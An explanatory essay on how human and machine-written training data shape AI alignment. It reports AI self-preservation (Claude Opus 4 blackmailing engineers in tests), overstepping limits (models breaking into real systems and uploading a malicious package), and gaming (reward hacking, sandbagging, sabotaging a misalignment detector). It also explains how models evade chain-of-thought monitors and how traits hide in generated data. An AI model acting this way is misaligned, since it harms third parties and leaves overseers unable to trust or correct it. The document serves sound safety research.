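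They also acknowledge serious risks. A system that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They compare adjusting a system's reward to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone games them, and say this process comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

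Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that choosing between measurements doesn't help if every available combination rewards something terrible. A very capable system rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise without end. If it were also penalized for signs of the user's distress, it could avoid the penalty by hiding them. Rewarding it for the user's satisfaction would give it a reason to deceive or pressure the user.

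His other objection is that developers can correct a system only as long as it doesn't anticipate the correction. A system that plans well enough would plan around correction as it would any other obstacle, and it might behave well until developers could no longer switch it off. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger, but the system would then lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

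This is a good reason not to rely on feedback alone for very capable systems. It is less persuasive for weaker systems whose mistakes people can notice and reverse, and Byrnes agrees that ordinary debugging works for now. He also hasn't proved that every reward is dangerous. The reward network could be a language model, which would have learned from human text that someone who wants to get fitter doesn't want to be a prisoner. Human data would then help even if the system being trained had never imitated a person. But training would still push that system towards any behaviour that the network wrongly scored highly.

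### What models can learn from people

Even if imitation keeps a model within the range of human behavior, that range includes fraud, torture and war. A good base model can continue a swindler's letter as well as it can a nurse's notes. A model trained by imitation may also behave in ways few people would. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023. The chatbot had reportedly learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

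Even so, human text has made it easier for AI to learn human values. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, researchers in 2019 were still debating whether AI could ever do this. Systems like AlphaGo Zero learned by trial and error in simulations, which offered no obvious way to teach them such values. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso now says that pretraining produces a model that understands human values "fairly innately". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further, saying that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining.

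A model can understand human values without being motivated by them, as a swindler does. Understanding is still useful, because developers can ask a model to be "harmless" without defining the word in code. But it doesn't determine how a model will behave when harming someone would help it succeed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

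Human writing may also make a model less safe, because it includes many stories about hostile machines. In tests set at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic as saying it believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

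Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts similar to the blackmail test made blackmail rarer but didn't improve behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Training on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, even though many of these texts had little in common with the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough without explanations of why it was good.

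According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the additional stories were synthetic. Slashdot reports that some earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. But Anthropic changed several parts of its training, so these figures alone can't show how much the stories contributed.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

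In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text more directly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. The models had the same design and differed mainly in their training text about AI.

The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the documents in the first stage, which the researchers replaced with other web text. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions in difficult situations,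 while the other's described AI systems choosing well.

Language models wrote all the added documents, in forms such as news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and science fiction. The two sets together contained almost 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short dilemmas with two possible actions and told it that it was an AI assistant. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The harmful option always offered an advantage such as more power or protection from being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from material on AI safety. The added documents covered the situations in the dilemmas based on articles and similar sources, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

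| Training text | Article dilemmas | Textbook dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results are more informative than the article results, which partly measure memory because each article dilemma had about 2,800 matching documents of each kind. In the textbook results, documents about good behaviour cut harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while documents about bad behaviour made no difference.

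Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, possibly because many of the added documents showed an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered text rarely showed an AI system facing such a choice, so the model trained on it may not have learned what was wrong with the harmful options. Training on text about deceit may therefore help a model avoid deceit, if the text also shows why someone would refuse to deceive.

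Tice and colleagues then gave the models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included documents about good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the article dilemmas, compared with 34% for the model whose earlier training used only unfiltered web text. The advantage lasted, but less than a tenth of the examples in the further training concerned safety, and those were mainly about misuse rather than the risks in the dilemmas.

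The model that had read about AI behaving badly also did better than the unfiltered model after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. So it could be a mistake to judge pretraining data only by how the base model behaves.

The method also takes fairly little training. In a separate comparison of finished models, adding the good examples throughout pretraining led to 13.2% harmful choices, and adding them only in the last 1% led to 15.2%. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

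However, choosing between two answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version and did not test RLVR, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last through the kind of training that Byrnes worries about. Documents about good behaviour also did not prevent models trained on a narrow kind of unsafe data from misbehaving more widely.

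*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews later studies that tested some of this by adding such documents between pretraining and later training. In one study, documents about a constitution improved behaviour on new tasks, and the effect lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, the benefits were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents. Results also depend on details of the training setup, so the method doesn't reliably protect a model against later training or pressure.

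In these experiments, what the text described affected the models' behavior more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. Removing web text about AI, much of it written by people, made the models behave better, and adding machine-written text helped even more. This is evidence against the idea that human origin makes data safe.

But the experiments show only that people don't have to write the particular examples that improve a model's behaviour. They don't show that a model could learn good behaviour without human data. The models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, and the language models that wrote the added documents had learned from people what honesty and harm are. Tice and colleagues also didn't compare machine-written documents with human-written ones that had the same content.

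### Selecting data instead of giving rewards

If written examples can change behaviour this much, perhaps developers could avoid rewards altogether. In one proposal, a classifier labels behaviour in the training data as good or bad. The model learns to predict the labelled data and then generates only behaviour labelled "good". It would still learn about deceit and cruelty, but as examples of bad behaviour.

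The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't encourage the model to look for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all plans, but one plan in a million is harmful and gets the highest possible score. A model that imitates the accepted plans would produce a harmful one about twice in a million attempts. A search through ten million plans for the highest score would have a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. Reinforcement learning searches less thoroughly, but it still pushes a model towards high-scoring plans, including those that score highly by mistake.

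The usual objection is that the most capable systems may need to do things for which no examples exist. An AI system that founded a successful company on a new idea couldn't simply copy earlier founders, and founders don't write down most of their thinking. Reinforcement learning can discover a strategy from its results, even if nobody has tried it.

A debate about board games shows that it is hard to say which tasks need reinforcement learning. One defender of the objection proposed a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move only four squares, and asked how a program could master it without reinforcement learning. The reply was that an ordinary chess program from before 2017, with its rules edited, would probably still play better than any human because it relied on searching through moves. This approach would not work as well for a new version of Go, since Go programs were much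 weaker than top players before they used neural networks.

When good examples don't exist, developers could have the model write new ones and train it on those the classifier accepts. But over many rounds, this method, called rejection sampling, would favour whatever the classifier accepts, much as reinforcement learning does, and the classifier would have to judge plans unlike any in its training data. Making the classifier reject anything unfamiliar would also make it reject the new ideas developers wanted.

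Data selection therefore looks more promising as preparation for reward-driven training than as a replacement for it. Tice and colleagues recommend using it alongside later training. They suggest that a model that already behaves much as developers want may be less likely to pick up a harmful goal early in that training and then hide it.

### Reckless behaviour in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 looked like the ruthless goal-seeking that Byrnes had predicted. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find hidden text on a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

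In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the episode with more signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

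Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July. The company first thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The open connection can't explain every such incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

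Other experiments support the idea that rewards caused some of this behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. In a simulation based on an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, this version attacked the platform in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's ordinary models did so. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason some models try harder than others to escape restricted test environments.

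But learning to cheat doesn't always make a model behave worse in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged a tool for detecting misalignment. The researchers prevented such wider effects by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, even though it still cheated. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, so the wider effects must have depended partly on how the model interpreted that behaviour. The model probably learned from human text that breaking a rule is different from doing something permitted.

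Anthropic's training records fit less well with the dilution claim, that reinforcement learning steadily wears away good behaviour. The share of Mythos 5's training attempts with mild self-serving reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, when under the dilution claim it should have risen. In more severe test scenarios, Claude Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 during reinforcement learning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

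What the training rewarded seems to have mattered more than how much training there was. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they were making the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning, which scored 5.2 on the same scale, and trained it on more of these and similar tasks. The resulting model scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

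Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 learned from its training simulations to assume that it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure. It had practised on fake websites where the intended solution was sometimes unavailable, and it occasionally justified guessing passwords or inventing data on the grounds, correct in that setting, that nothing was real. Overextending that assumption would be a different problem from losing a concern for others that it had learned from people.

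People also rationalise, and security professionals attack systems when they believe an exercise allows it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. A careless person could have made the same mistake. Anthropic found no single cause, and it is hard to tell how much of the recklessness came from reward and how much from human habits without comparing the model to an equally capable one trained only by imitation.

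The newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. So further reinforcement learning probably doesn't always make a model's visible behaviour worse. The result is weaker evidence about the hidden ruthlessness that Byrnes fears, because a model that behaved well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave could get the same scores. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents. But in the simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they believed it was real.

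## Readable reasoning and hidden traits in generated data

Anthropic could tell that its newer models had recognised the simulation because they wrote that they had in their chains of thought. Human text probably helped make this possible. A model that learned from English tends to reason in English, so people and monitoring programs can read its plans and stop it, even if it has no human kindness.

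### Why models reason in words

Pretraining favours readable reasoning because it makes models write the way people write. RLVR doesn't, because it checks only the final answer. If the correct answer is 42, a model that reaches it gets the same reward whether it wrote a clear derivation or a page of unreadable text. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning treats the chain of thought much like the model's internal activity, and changes it only through its contribution to the rewarded answer.

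Byrnes uses this to estimate how much reward has changed today's models. Their reasoning is sometimes odd, but it is far closer to ordinary prose than to random tokens. If reward had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to have drifted much further from English, so he concludes that most of their ability still comes from imitation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks most of the ability comes from imitation, and he therefore expects the reasoning to stay readable for some time unless developers change how they train models.

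Using both arguments together would be circular. Shah's argument needs separate evidence that ability comes from imitation, such as the experiments on base models described earlier. Byrnes's argument relies on a weaker inference, because models might keep writing English even after reward had changed them substantially. Mathematicians often reach a new idea through hunches they can't put into words, and then write it up in ordinary prose. Reward could similarly change how a model chooses its next step without changing the language it writes in.

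The lack of pressure on the chain of thought also has an advantage. If training penalises answers that reveal an intention to cheat but ignores the reasoning before them, it does little to teach the model to hide the intention in that reasoning.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, warned that models rewarded for results might learn to write plausible reasoning that carries extra information only they can use. One reader replied that a model that writes down its steps is still safer than an equally capable one that does all its reasoning internally, and that developers could regularly paraphrase the written reasoning to remove hidden messages.

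### Readable is not the same as complete

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that a monitor needs in a model's written reasoning. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Training on human text helps explain legibility, but a model can write perfect English and still leave out the step that decided its answer.

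*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut, in which the prompt affects the answer directly as well as through the chain of thought, so the written steps may only rationalise the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often used such a hint without mentioning it, and others in which models kept writing reasoning steps long after they had settled on an answer. Models can also give correct answers after invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that if this happens often, the steps are poor evidence of how the model found the answer.

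Chains of thought are more reliable when a model can't solve the task without them. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do three steps internally before it writes a token. That model has to write down at least three intermediate results. A model that can do all 12 steps internally only has to write the answer.

Better imitation can therefore make models harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for this correlation. This fits the earlier point that predicting a text can take more inference than writing it. It also limits Shah's argument, because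 imitation may keep the written reasoning in plain English while more and more of the reasoning goes unwritten. Architecture changes that let a model compute more before each token also make it harder to monitor, whatever data it learned from.

### What monitors can still see

A chain of thought is also less useful to a monitor if the model can change it on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this. In one task, models had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models followed such instructions in their reasoning less than 10% of the time, but did much better in their final answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 noticed that it had used a forbidden word and then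 used it four more times.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools.

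OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, but the concern is that monitors would be less likely to catch it when it did.

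Monitoring still has some value. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. In simulated security tests of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model often acknowledged its task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

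It isn't clear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the decline. In the March study, RLVR made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase control. The effect probably depends on the details of training, so "less human data" is too simple an explanation.

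Developers can also train for informative reasoning directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a model earned a reward when its chain of thought carried more information, in Shannon's sense, about its output. This made three models easier to monitor after other training had made their reasoning less informative. So human text isn't the only source of informative reasoning, but it may still be needed to keep reasoning legible, since a private code can carry as much information as plain English.

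### A preference hidden in numbers

Data from a model can also affect another model in ways that nobody can see by reading it. Cloud and colleagues described this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls".
2. Ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
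4. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of a teacher instructed to love owls chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although they never saw the instruction or any mention of owls. Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained teachers to misbehave broadly, and these teachers passed the misbehaviour on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

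Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. The student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training loss is the squared difference between the outputs, then approximately:

step = η JᵀJΔ

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

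J describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes, and η sets the size of the step. The second line measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It can't be negative, whatever the training data is about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with J = (1, 2). If the teacher's parameters change by (3, 1), its output rises by 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. To match it, the student changes its parameters in proportion to 5 × (1, 2), or (5, 10). Both parameters increase, as the teacher's did, though in different proportions. If the student had started with different parameters from the teacher's, the gap between their outputs would also reflect that difference, and the argument would fail.

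The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep following the teacher, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three meaningless ones. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student then saw only images of random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

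On average, the student recognised 55% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that all the outputs depend on the same inner layers, so learning digits also changes the meaningless outputs. The student's training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction, but these tiny contributions added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed them from each step, the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

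### How robust the effect is

Two later studies reached different conclusions about whether this should worry developers. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all its parameters. The add-on's rank limits how many directions each part of the model can change in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

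Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point, which developers often use to prevent side effects, also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suspect that the simplest way to reproduce the teacher's numbers is to adopt its preference.

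*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroys the effect. The instructions a model receives matter too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher while telling it that it was ChatGPT. Under that instruction, the model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers. Under its usual instruction, it did so in less than 1%, down from 9% before fine-tuning. This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but a test under one set of instructions can miss a trait that appears under another.

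Sharing a base model matters most when the data consists of numbers. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, teachers that answered ordinary questions did pass their preferences to different models. But people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference in those answers, so that result may come from imperfect filtering.

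### Why reading the data isn't enough

Gisler and colleagues tried to rule out such traces. They asked GPT-4.1 nano to paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes while instructing it to love a particular animal. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases. This copy chose the animal more often than one trained on paraphrases written without the instruction, by 19 percentage points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and about 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves. The result for owls wasn't statistically significant.

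The preference spread even through sentences that contradicted it. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious or ugly, its student still chose dolphins 18 points more often. The teacher's choice of words was apparently enough to pass on the preference, although Gisler and colleagues couldn't fully rule out small differences in meaning, and they tested only one model.

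A better filter wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the effect depends on the student as well as the data. The same list of numbers can give one model a preference for owls and have almost no effect on a model with a different base, so no one could tell from the list alone whether it is safe. The danger is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on text from a closely related model, as they do when a model generates its own training data. A new model that starts from random parameters shares no starting point with the models that wrote parts of its corpus, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this kind of transfer.

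Developers could instead try to find which pieces of data caused a trait. One method compares several teachers with different preferences and looks for the few places where they would write different numbers. Ignoring those places during training largely removes the effect, but a developer has to build the other teachers and have some idea which trait to look for. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested methods that estimate each token's influence on the student's behaviour. The most influential 10% of tokens had the same effect on one model's preference for dogs as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and it mostly failed on another model when it ranked whole lists instead of tokens. These methods also start from a known behaviour, so they can't show that data is free of unknown ones.

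### Detecting machine text in a corpus

A developer who wants to avoid all this might try to remove machine-written text. If the text comes without a record of its origin, the developer has to infer it from statistics. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus on three measurements: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Machine text tends to have fewer rare phrases and to produce less disagreement. The score measures how unusual the corpus is compared with text from before chatbots became common:

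s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements for the corpus, μ contains their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. If they varied independently and were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from average, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

The score ranked corpora by how much machine text they contained, even when that text came from a model family not used to develop the method. A simple threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended, but a better-calibrated one came close to the intended rate. The experiments were small, covered only English, and assumed that nobody was trying to avoid detection. The method also can't identify who wrote a given sentence.

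Filtering documents one by one removes some human text and leaves some machine text. Suppose a corpus contains 500 human and 500 machine documents, and a detector catches 90% of the machine ones but wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. After filtering, 450 human and 50 machine documents remain, so a tenth of the "human" corpus is still machine-written. The errors wouldn't be random. A detector may wrongly flag contracts, medical notes and program code because they are naturally repetitive, and the machine documents that survive will be those that most resemble human writing.

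Even a perfect detector couldn't correctly label some texts as either human-written or model-written. If a nurse dictates observations, a model turns them into a report, and the nurse corrects two sentences, the nurse supplied the facts but the model chose most of the words. The report may be as good evidence about the patient as one the nurse typed, but Gisler and colleagues' results suggest that its wording could carry a trait of the model.

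Collecting only text from before chatbots became common would avoid such cases, but it would leave out everything that has happened since. It still wouldn't guarantee that the data was free of a model's influence, because a model can pass on a preference by choosing among texts it didn't write. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated, a model with a hidden preference picked examples from existing collections of better and worse answers. It kept those in which the preference most raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Student models trained on the selected examples picked up the preference, and one of the collections contained only replies that people had posted on Reddit. A "human-only" label therefore has to cover who selected the data as well as who wrote it.

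### Tracing influence and judging quality

Developers often use human origin as a sign of quality, but they can usually check quality by running code, comparing claims with sources, or training a small model on the data and testing it. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from machine text. People write plenty of text that would fail quality checks, and a "human" label is useful mainly when those checks are impractical.

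A record of origin is much harder to replace when the aim is to trace a model's influence, because the text may contain no visible sign of it. The record would need to identify the model and version that wrote or selected each document, the instructions the model was following, and any filters applied afterwards, rather than just label the text "synthetic". With this information, developers could examine the source model for unwanted traits, which Gisler and colleagues suggest may work where inspecting its text fails. They could also avoid fine-tuning a model on text from a related model they suspect of having those traits. If a model turned out to be misaligned a year after it had written part of a corpus, they would know which documents to remove and which later models to test.
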